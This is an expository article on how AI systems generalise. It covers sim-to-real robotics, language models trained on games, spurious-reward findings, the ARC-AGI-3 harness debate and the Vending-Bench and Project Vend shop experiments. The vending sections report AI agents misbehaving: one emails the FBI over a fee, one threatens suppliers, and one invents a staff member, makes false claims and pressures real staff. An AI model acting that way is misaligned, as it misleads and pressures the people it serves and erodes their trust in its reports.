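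This partly supports Brooks's complaint that simulations are doomed to succeed. The policy with hand-set ranges succeeded in simulation, and its weakness appeared only on the real hand. But the same tests show that training in simulation can work when it is varied enough.

The reward can also help prepare a robot for reality. In *DeXtreme* (2022), another hand learned to turn a cube entirely in simulation, with randomised physics. Its reward penalised high joint speeds and sudden changes of movement, which discouraged motions that a real hand might not be able to follow.

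Very wide ranges can make a policy cautious, because it must cope with conditions it will never meet. Caution is a serious drawback in a race. Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich therefore used real measurements to train Swift, a racing drone described in *Nature* in 2023. After training it in simulation, they flew it on the real track for less than a minute and recorded where its motion and position estimates differed from the simulator's. They added models of these differences to the simulator and trained the policy further. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions and set the fastest time.

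This approach can correct errors that nobody thought of randomising, but only under conditions like those in the recorded flights. A change in lighting could have made Swift's cameras less reliable, and Swift had not learned to keep flying after a crash, which human pilots often do. In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat human champions in Abu Dhabi. It also used a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in simulation. Because its makers had not organised the competition, the result is stronger evidence than a race on a laboratory's own track.

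All these robots practised the same task in simulation that they later performed in reality. A hand that practises turning cubes will not learn to tie a shoelace, however much the friction varies. Language models trained on games face a larger change, because they are tested on a different task.

### From Snake to mathematics

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small language model that can read images, on two games. In Snake, the model received a ten-by-ten board with two snakes and had to name the best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it received two pictures of an object and had to say whether the object had turned by 90° or 180°. A correct answer earned 1 point, and the correct format earned 0.1. They then tested it on other problems, without training it on any mathematics in between. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

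| Test | Before training | After Snake | After both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with pictures | 47.7 | 49.4 | 50.6 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 55.0 | 57.1 |
| Arithmetic about pictures of 3D objects | 54.9 | 82.6 | 81.7 |
| College subjects | 45.7 | 46.2 | 47.7 |

Arithmetic about pictures accounts for 70% of Snake's combined gain on the first three tests. General mathematics improved by only 1.7 points, even with hints in the game's instructions that another language model had written. One hint was to find the nearest apple by calculating distances along the grid. Without the hints, general mathematics improved by just 0.3 points, although arithmetic about pictures still reached 80.4%. The games therefore seem to have helped mainly with spatial problems.

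The model also played seven Atari games it had not trained on, and its total score rose from 1,253 to 2,251. Ms. Pac-Man accounted for 70% of the increase, partly because it awards more points than most of the other games. In Breakout the score fell from 9 to 0.

Two controls support the claim that the model learned something from Snake. When Xie and colleagues replaced the correct moves with random ones, the average on the first three tests changed by no more than about a point, whereas normal training raised it by 13 points. When they trained the model to imitate correct moves instead of using reinforcement learning, the average fell by 1.9 points.

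But three models that other groups had trained from the same base model, on mathematics and similar problems, scored between 79% and 83% on arithmetic about pictures. Perhaps all these kinds of training teach a skill that the test requires. Or the base model may already have had most of the skill and lost points for something easy to correct, such as the way it wrote its answers.

### Learning by playing against itself

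*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained language models through self-play on noughts and crosses, a three-card version of poker and a simple trading game. The only reward came at the end of a game: +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

One network played both sides, which made training unstable because the two sides of a game can have unequal chances of winning. The researchers therefore subtracted from each result the running average for that side of that game. If the first player in noughts and crosses averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, a win, worth 1, counts as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing out its reasoning, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12%.

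The researchers tested five models on eight sets of problems, six in mathematics and two in science and other subjects. For comparison, they also trained each model to imitate 25,000 winning games by a larger model. The table gives the average scores.

| Model | Before training | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
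| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Qwen3-4B-Base gained 10.5 points, and training on the poker game alone gave it 9.4. That is a surprisingly large gain in mathematics from a game with three cards. Liu and colleagues suggest that models learn habits of reasoning from games. They had another language model look for three such habits in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. They calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, which is unsurprising, since fewer mathematics problems require them. These figures are compatible with transfer, but the models had probably seen plenty of reasoning by cases in ordinary text before they played any games.

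The three models with large gains were all base models, which have learned to continue text but have little training in following instructions. The other two already had that training, and neither gained more than two points. Against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the base model won 17.5% of its games of noughts and crosses, fewer than a player that moved at random. In a dice game outside the training set, the base model won 0.2%, while an instruction-tuned model with no game training won 97.6%. Such a large difference in a simple game probably has more to do with following the rules and the answer format than with reasoning. Self-play may have corrected the same weakness in mathematics.

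### Gains from random rewards

Also in June 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues showed in *Spurious Rewards* how misleading such gains can be. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with several kinds of reward, most of which did not depend on the correct answer. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems.

| What earned the reward | Gain in percentage points |
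|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the model must already have had most of the ability the test measured. Rewarding correct answers also helped a Llama and an OLMo model, but rewarding them by coin toss or for wrong answers had little effect or made them worse.

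Shao and colleagues found that the training had strengthened one habit. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote its reasoning as computer code, although it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of answers right when it did this and 28.0% when it did not. Training raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%, even when the rewards were random.

It is less obvious how random rewards can strengthen anything. The training method samples several answers to a problem and makes those with above-average reward more likely. If coin tosses decide the rewards, the increases and decreases should cancel out. In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, a rule that limits how much one round of training can change a probability.

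Suppose the limit is 20%. If a word has a probability of 0.10, clipping stops raising it further above 0.12 and stops lowering it further below 0.08. For a word with a probability of 0.90, the lower limit is 0.72, but the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach. Clipping therefore stops likely words from falling too far but never stops them from rising, so over many rounds the model does more of what it already tended to do.

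Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered a different explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that the model had seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. For problems published after the model, the figure was zero. On newly generated arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data, only correct rewards steadily improved the model's performance.

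The memorisation is hard to dispute, but it may not be the whole explanation. The long arithmetic problems are not only new but also a different kind of problem from those in MATH-500, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) also found that random or wrong rewards improved a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, where it almost never used code. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and describes it as unresolved. It cites a third account, in which clipping has too little effect to matter and a strong model from any family can benefit from random rewards.

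The wording of the problems also matters. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an OLMo model with random rewards on meaningless strings of text. Putting an ordinary instruction to solve a mathematics problem in front of each string sharply changed the outcome. They think the instruction brings out useful behaviour, and random updates can then reinforce some of it. They propose using random-reward training to find out how much ability a model already has.

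### Telling a new skill from an old one

The most direct control for a study of game training is to keep the games and randomise the reward. Xie and colleagues did this, and it is the best evidence that their gains depended on playing Snake correctly. Liu and colleagues trained a model against an opponent that moved at random, which made the model's performance collapse. They argue that the collapse counts against random rewards as the explanation for the gains. But a good player still beats a random opponent more often, so the reward was not random. A closer test would let the model play itself as usual and decide the winner by coin toss.

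Even a random-reward control cannot prove that a skill is new, because correct rewards may just be better at bringing out an old one. Researchers therefore need to know how well the original model can do under good conditions. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse on problems presented in a chat format, and that much of the apparent gain from training only made up for this. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly warns that leaving out the usual request to put the answer in a box can substantially change a model's score before training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that training should at least beat prompting the original model with a few worked examples, which requires no extra training.

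The scoring program can also create a gain. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, examined models that other groups had trained on mathematics and that then improved on general multiple-choice tests. Many scoring programs look for the answer in a box. Before the mathematics training, the models often wrote the right answer in a sentence instead, and the programs marked it wrong.

Lyu rescored the same stored answers with a program that accepted both forms. On one science test, the gain fell from 30.6 points to 9.8, so 68% of the original gain came from a change of format. Across four pairs of models with about seven billion weights, format accounted for 82% of the gain. In a larger pair, trained differently, it accounted for almost none.

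This may affect *SPIRAL*. When its training became unstable, the model's replies shrank to little more than a boxed move, so the games appear to have used the same answer format as many mathematics tests. Playing them could then have raised scores by teaching the model where to write its answer. However, the models that imitated winning games presumably learned the format too, and Qwen3-4B-Base still scored 4.8 points higher after self-play than after imitation. That difference is better evidence of improved reasoning than the full 10.5-point gain.

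The table lists the controls in the main experiments of the two studies.

| Control | *Play to Generalize* | *SPIRAL* |
|---|---|---|
| Random reward on the same games | Yes, almost no gain | No, a random opponent instead |
| Imitation of good play | Yes, scores fell | Yes, about half the gain for Qwen3-4B-Base |
| Several model families | No | Yes, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2 points |
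| Worked examples for the original model | No | On two of the eight tests |
| Second scoring program | No | No |

Self-play still raised Qwen3-4B-Base's scores by 9.5 and 11.3 points on the two tests where the original model was given worked examples, about the same as on the other tests. That makes it less likely that a poor prompt explains the whole gain.

Later studies have addressed some other weaknesses. *GIFT* (2026) criticises earlier work for using too few kinds of game. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) includes an experiment with 50 environments (five games and nine variants of each), and tests models from several families on mathematics and 15 held-out games. *GlyphBench* (2026) trains the same starting model separately on games, mathematics and code, then scores the three resulting models on the same reasoning problems. This comparison can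 show whether games teach a model anything that ordinary training problems do not.

Winning a game earns the same reward whether the player reasoned well or used a trick that works only in that game, so *Stratagem* (2026) adds a reward for reasoning that looks abstract enough to apply elsewhere. The paper reports substantial gains, especially in competition mathematics. But the added reward favours general reasoning directly, which makes it harder to say how much the games contributed.

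Another way to test whether training added a new skill is to give the original model many attempts at the same problem. If it has a 5% chance of success each time, it has a 1 − 0.95^32, or about 81%, chance of succeeding at least once in 32 attempts. Training that raises its success rate on a single attempt to 50% may therefore only have made an existing ability more reliable.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) used this measure on a model trained on logic puzzles and no mathematics problems. The study separated the effect of reinforcement learning from that of an earlier imitation stage, and found that reinforcement learning on the puzzles improved results on hard mathematics. Adding a reward for unusual reasoning raised the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts by a further seven percentage points. It is less likely, but still possible, that this increase came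 only from the model becoming more reliable at problems it could already solve, because a model that can solve a problem once in a thousand attempts will still fail all 32 about 97% of the time.

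## Language models playing Pokémon and ARC-AGI-3

Researchers can test how far a language model gets in a game without training it on games first. In February 2025 the AI company Anthropic began a public stream of its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing Pokémon Red, a 1990s role-playing game. The player explores a large map, collects creatures and must beat eight gym leaders to finish the game. Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat three gym leaders in Anthropic's tests, whereas an older Claude model had failed to leave the house where the story begins.

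To play a video game, a language model needs a harness, the software that supplies its observations, memory and tools. Anthropic's harness for Pokémon Red gave Claude screenshots, notes it could edit, and commands for pressing buttons or walking to a chosen spot on the screen. An independent developer built a more elaborate harness for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which finished the almost identical Pokémon Blue in May 2025. This harness turned data from the game's memory into text and kept a map of the places Gemini had visited. Gemini could also call on extra copies of itself with instructions for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles.

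Google's technical report on Gemini 2.5 gives a time of 813 hours for that run, during which the developer kept changing the harness. A second run, with the harness fixed from the start, took about half as long. These times depend on how quickly the company's servers reply as well as on how well the model plays. Other runs were measured in steps. OpenAI's GPT-5 finished Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps in August 2025. A step is one reply from the model, which in some harnesses can contain many button presses. A model that reads its position from the game's memory also has an easier task than one that must work it out from an image. So finishing in fewer hours or steps doesn't show that one model plays better than another.

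By 2026 the best models needed less help. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, with a harness that supplied only pictures. According to Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, Anthropic's Fable 5 also beat FireRed from screenshots.

No harness can make Pokémon unfamiliar to a model, because fans have written guides to the game for decades. A model may have learned the gym leaders' weaknesses from its training data before it starts to play.

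### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded, set up a game studio to make games that could not have been described in any model's training data. It released them as a benchmark in March 2026, and its paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes the design. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between turns, so there is no penalty for thinking slowly.

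Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The message to the models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win" and otherwise contains only instructions for submitting a move. The player has to experiment, work out the rules, guess the goal and then plan how to reach it.

ARC-AGI-3's designers built the games only from ideas they expected everyone to have, such as that objects persist and collide, that things fall, and that some objects pursue goals. They left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green meaning "go". They considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. They also ran random players for up to a million moves to make sure that nobody could get past the later levels by luck. The first level of each game is a tutorial and can be easier. In ls20,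 random play wins it once in 355 tries.

ARC-AGI-3 has 135 games, 25 of which are public and open for anyone to play. The foundation tests companies' models on 55 semi-private games, which it has to send to the companies' servers, so some information could leak. It keeps the other 55 fully private for a competition on the website Kaggle, where the programs run without internet access.

The foundation made the private games unlike the public ones because it believes companies trained models on imitations of the puzzles in its two earlier benchmarks. Those puzzles were static. The test-taker saw a few pairs of coloured grids, worked out the rule that turned one grid of each pair into the other, and applied it to a new grid. The puzzles used for official scoring were secret but resembled the published ones, so a company could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers,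 then train it on the successful reasoning, perhaps millions of times.

When the ARC Prize Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the prompt contained grids of numbers but didn't mention colours. In its reasoning, the model still matched 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as ARC puzzles do. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC puzzles during training, but it doesn't show that it was trained on millions of imitation puzzles.

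The private games of ARC-AGI-3 have mostly different mechanics from the public ones, which makes them a harder test of generalisation than new CoinRun levels. Sources disagree on which set is more difficult overall. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as significantly harder, but ARC Prize later stated in its testing policy that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's results fit the paper's description better, since it scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official semi-private test.

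### Counting moves

The score rewards a player for needing few moves. For each level, the foundation takes the people who completed it on their first try and uses the median number of moves as the human baseline. (With an even number of people, it takes the higher of the two middle values.) An AI that completes the level earns

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

If the baseline is 10 moves, an AI that takes 10 scores 100%, one that takes 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. Squaring the ratio penalises wasted moves heavily, so an AI cannot score well by trying everything. Only moves in the game count, so a model can think for an hour or run a program between moves without losing points.

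The game score is an average of the level scores, weighted by level number, so later levels count for more. With five levels, the weights add up to 15. An AI that matches the human baseline on levels 1 to 3 and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40%. If it also completes level 4 in twice the human number of moves, it gets 0.25 for that level, and its game score rises to (6 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or about 47%. The paper uses five levels in its examples, but the public games have between six and ten. In a ten-level game, matching humans on only the first three levels gives a score of 6/55, or about 11%.

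An AI that beats the baseline can earn more than 100% on a level, but the paper gives two different limits. Its text limits the score for a level to 115%. Its equation limits the ratio of moves to 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a score of 1.15² = 1.3225, or about 132%. ARC Prize's scoring documentation also gives 115% as the maximum for a level.

Suppose an AI finishes a five-level game, beats the baseline easily on the first four levels, and takes twice the human number of moves on the fifth:

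- limit of 1.15 on the level score: (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.25)/15 = 85%
- limit of 1.15 before squaring: (10 × 1.3225 + 5 × 0.25)/15 = 96.5%

The difference matters only for an AI that plays some levels better than people and others worse, because a second limit prevents extra credit from making up for unfinished levels. An AI that completes four of five levels can earn at most 10/15, or about 67%, for the game.

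ARC Prize added the extra credit after launch. Originally, the baseline was the second-best person's result on each level, and no level could earn more than 100%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) dates the current rules to 14 April. The foundation changed the rules after finding a level where an unlucky early choice could rule out the shortest solution, so the second-best result partly depended on luck. The change raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

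### How well people play

The foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, which is true in the sense that at least two people finished each one. But individual attempts often failed, as ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* shows for the 25 public games. Members of the public played these at a test centre in San Francisco and finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 14 who tried bp35 did.

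OpenAI estimated from the published records that the average tester would score about 48% on the public games. An AI that scores 100% therefore plays better than a typical person, partly because the baseline excludes everyone who failed to complete the level.

### The argument over harnesses

The foundation's first policy was to test models without tools or any special harness. Every model received the same short prompt, and its replies carried over to its next turn. The foundation wanted to measure the model, not the ingenuity of people who had studied the games. In an extreme case, a "harness" that replays recorded human moves needs no intelligence and scores over 95% on the public games.

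The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the 25 public games, then tested the harnesses on all of them. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87. It scored 0.0% on BP35 with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that gains from specially engineered harnesses do not carry over from seen games to unseen ones.

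The example is weaker support for this than it seems. The Decoder, a news site, described one game as known and the other as unfamiliar, but according to the paper, neither was among the three games the researchers had worked with. If so, the harness worked on one new game and failed on another. BP35 is also much harder for people. Two of 14 finished it, while six of 12 finished TR87. A later entry from the same Duke team on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* has a self-reported average of 50.2% on the public games. That score would be hard to reach if the design worked only on the games it was built around.

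The Duke harness contained no solutions. It saved a full record of the game and let the model search it by writing short programs, because a single picture has 4,096 cells and the record soon becomes too long for a model to read in full. It is a matter of judgement whether this counts as help with ARC-AGI-3 or as an ordinary memory, and OpenAI raised the same question in July.

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% had puzzled OpenAI, since the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics. OpenAI staff read through the model's games and found two causes in the official harness. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes in its replies, but it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000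 characters.

OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much output. OpenAI uses these settings in its own products, and they contain nothing about ARC-AGI-3.

OpenAI ran this test itself on the public games, so people were wrong to compare the 38.3% with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had scored on the official test. But OpenAI used the same games before and after, and the increase is large. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in response, still ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general settings that any customer could use, so long as the settings and costs were clearly reported, even though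 companies would then be tested under different conditions.

The foundation now publishes results from two setups. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward notes the model saves, which makes models easier to compare. Its provider adapter uses each model provider's own methods for preserving reasoning and compacting long conversations, which is closer to how people use the models. Neither setup is neutral, because a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when a harness discards that reasoning.

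### From 0.5% to 100%

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four models tested at ARC-AGI-3's launch, with 0.50% on the semi-private games. A model could score about that much by matching people on the first level of six of the 55 games, assuming six levels per game, and completing nothing else. Newer models did no better that spring. The blogger ddxgz reports 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

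By the end of July, the best official score was about 30%. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter. The table lists only results on the semi-private games. The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the foundation's annual results.

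| Model | 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – |

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gave only the 99.9% score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared this score with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between 7.8% and 62.7%, which is still an eightfold increase between two models released the same year.

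The foundation ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies. With the standard harness, the score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum. With the adapter, effort made little difference. TNW reports 96.7% with effort set to "none", and the foundation reports between 98.4% and 99.9% at medium effort and above. Much of the extra thinking in the standard harness seems to have gone into rebuilding what the model had already worked out on earlier turns. The better results also cost less, because a model that finishes in fewer moves makes fewer calls. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, and the 62.7% run cost $26,098.

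Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels, so it didn't reach these scores by trying everything. ARC Prize says it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the game's state and planning moves.

Outside teams can test their harnesses on the public games, and entries on the community leaderboard range from 5.2% to 100%. Several of the best have the model write a copy of the game as a Python program, so that it can plan in this copy without making real moves. One of these, Retrodict, saves every picture and makes the model show that its proposed rules reproduce everything seen so far before it makes another real move. Strands Agents reports 99.95% with its harness for Claude Opus 5, the model that scored 30.2% officially. It presumably used the public games too, since outsiders have no others. Adding tools is not enough by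 itself, because the 5.2% entry was a general-purpose agent with memory and the ability to run code, which the foundation had adapted to the benchmark.

The Kaggle competition uses hidden games and bans outside help, so entrants must use open models that fit on limited hardware. Tufa Labs led in June with a small language model that, according to ARC Prize, plays by writing and running Python. It later won with 72.56%, but the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another system, which scored 75.56% on the leaderboard visible to entrants during the competition. The final ranking is separate, so the two scores are not comparable.

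Frieder's system ran a compressed version of an open model on one graphics processor for nine hours. The agent tested guesses about the rules with short series of moves. It recorded confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful programs in files, which it could read after its working memory filled up. Nobody trained it on the hidden games, though part of the run used a version of the model trained further, by reinforcement learning, on the agent's earlier records. Frieder attributes the result to many design choices rather than to any single one.

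### What the rise says about general ability

Models have become much better at working out the rules of small, unfamiliar games. A change of harness can't explain the whole rise in scores, because results with the standard harness also went from 0.5% to 81.2% in nine months. Memorised solutions can't easily explain it either, because the semi-private games were not published and the companies agreed not to keep them.

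Skill at ARC-AGI-3 games may not carry over to other tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation acknowledges that a company can overfit to a whole type of game without seeing the test. It could generate thousands of games with 64 × 64 grids and hidden rules, and train a model to explore them efficiently. Like the CoinRun agents trained on 16,000 levels, the model would then be good at new examples of a familiar kind of game. The format has been public since a preview in July 2025, and developers had submitted nearly a million scorecards for the public games by April 2026. There is no public evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic trained their models this way, but neither has published enough about its training to rule it out.

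The foundation had expected its scores to track broader progress, but the results are mixed. Sol could prove a famous conjecture while scoring 7.8%, so a low score on the standard test did not indicate weak reasoning. Astra's high score did not guarantee a general improvement either. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on Artificial Analysis's index of many tests, the same as the model it replaced. It was better at long office projects and produced fewer false statements, but it was worse at scientific programming, banking support and reasoning over long texts. On a separate index of coding agents, it was level with Claude Opus 5, whose official ARC-AGI-3 score was half as high.

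An average can hide real gains, and one model's results aren't enough to show how well the score predicts other abilities. But if learning unfamiliar games drew on the same ability as those other tasks, we would expect such a large jump to show up in more of them. Faisal reports that the competition's organisers connect the rise with the year's mathematical proofs, which they think require the same planning, memory and exploration. They may be right, but both advances came in the same year, in models that were improving in many ways at once, and nobody has yet shown that progress on one caused or predicted progress on the other.

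The harness gap matters in practice because a model's performance on a long task can depend on what it is able to remember. In December, the same GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% or 100% depending on how it kept its reasoning between moves. The foundation had foreseen that companies would build good ideas from outside harnesses into their own products, just as prompts asking models to reason step by step led to models that do so by default. If that continues, scores without a harness will describe systems that hardly anyone uses.

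The score also doesn't account for cost or thinking time. Astra's best run cost about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers at most $140 for a session of around nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished, or roughly $20 a game. In September, it was still cheaper to have a person solve an unfamiliar puzzle, but AI prices fall quickly, so this comparison will become outdated.

### Togelius's argument

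In 2026, Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University and a co-author of *Measuring Intelligence through Games*, and colleagues argued that language models fail at games they have not seen. If so, their successes in famous games reflect the guides they were trained on more than their ability to play. The first ARC-AGI-3 scores fitted this argument well, as did Ying and colleagues' test on simplified popular games, in which every model averaged far below the median person.

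The claim no longer holds as a general statement. The semi-private games are new to the models by design, and Astra, using the adapter, completed nearly all of them in fewer moves than people needed. OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a commercial game released after the model's training data ended. That is weaker evidence, since the game is a sequel and people have written a great deal about the original.

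Good results on turn-based grid games still do not show that a model could learn an unfamiliar action game from its screen as quickly as a person would. ARC-AGI-3 removes most of what makes a new commercial game difficult. Its designers chose turns over continuous play to test reasoning rather than reflexes or perception, and the model receives each picture as exact cell values. In results surveyed by Luo and colleagues, Sol did much worse when the games kept running while it chose its next move.

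The ARC-AGI-3 games are also short, and most people who finished one needed less than ten minutes or so. Every level has an end, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, so a player who has worked out a game's rules can rely on them until the last level. Someone running a shop, by contrast, has to keep checking whether last month's rules still apply. ARC Prize itself notes that the games lack the real world's complexity and open-endedness, and does not regard Astra's score as proof of human-level general intelligence. Its next benchmark, planned for early 2027, is meant to test whether models can invent new ideas.

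## A simulated vending business and a real one

OpenAI's robot hand performed the same task in simulation and in reality, so researchers could compare the two. Researchers have tested language models in a similar way by having them run a small business. In February 2025 Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, published Vending-Bench, in which a language model manages a simulated vending machine. By the end of March, a Claude model was running a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with Andon Labs' help.

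### The simulated machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gives an agent $500 and charges it $2 a day to operate a vending machine with 12 slots. The agent has to find products, order them by email, set prices and collect the cash. It instructs a second agent to do physical jobs such as restocking. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time. A run lasts 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row.

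The agent looks up real wholesalers on the web and writes to them. The language model GPT-4o plays the wholesaler and bases its replies on information about the real company. Ordered goods arrive a few days later.

The customers are a formula. For each product, GPT-4o picks a reference price, the daily sales at that price, and the price elasticity, which is how strongly sales respond to a change in price. The simplest formula that fits this description is

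daily sales = base sales × (1 + elasticity × (price − reference price) / reference price)

The simulator then adjusts the result for the weekday, the month, the weather and the variety of products, and adds some random noise.

Suppose a drink costs the agent $1 and has a reference price of $2, base sales of 10 and an elasticity of −1.5. At $2 the agent sells 10 drinks and makes a profit of $10. At $2.20 it sells 8.5 on average and makes $10.20, and at $2.40 it sells 7 and makes $9.80. A small price increase therefore raises profit, but the agent doesn't know the reference price, base sales or elasticity, so it has to experiment with prices.

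The score is the agent's net worth at the end of the run: its cash, the money still in the machine, and the unsold stock at wholesale prices.

### Profits and breakdowns

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task played once, for five hours, using the same text commands.

| Player | Average net worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
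|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with a far higher net worth than the person, but it also had more time. The person's run covered 67 simulated days, while Sonnet kept selling for 102 days on average. Its results varied widely, and in its worst run it sold nothing.

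Most breakdowns began when the agent read a delivery date in a supplier's email and tried to restock the machine that morning, before the goods had arrived. A person could have checked again later. In its shortest run, Sonnet declared the business closed, noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, and wrote an email reporting the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku threatened a supplier with legal action at one second's notice over goods that had already arrived.

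Running out of memory doesn't seem to explain these failures. The day a model's memory filled up was only weakly correlated with the day it stopped selling (0.17 across nine models), and GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory.

### A shop in the office

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase of the real shop, which lasted about a month. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes, change prices and talk to customers on Slack, an office messaging service. It could also use email to order goods and hire Andon Labs staff to restock the shelves. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, without telling Claudius.

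Claudius quickly found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for dangerous ones, but it lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. For a while, it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking its costs. The shop's value fell most when Claudius bought many metal cubes and then sold them at a loss.

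Claudius also gave discount codes to people who talked it into them, and gave some items away. Anthropic employees got 25% off, a discount that loses money on anything priced less than a third above cost. For example, a snack that costs the shop $3 and is listed at $3.90 sells for about $2.93. When an employee pointed out that Anthropic staff made up 99% of the customers, Claudius agreed that the discount was a problem and announced an end to discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

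On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee called Sarah, who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the cartoon Simpsons' home address. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected, it tried to email Anthropic's security team many times. It then recorded an imaginary meeting in which security explained its behaviour as an April Fool's joke, and went back to work. Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode.

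### New models, new tools and a manager

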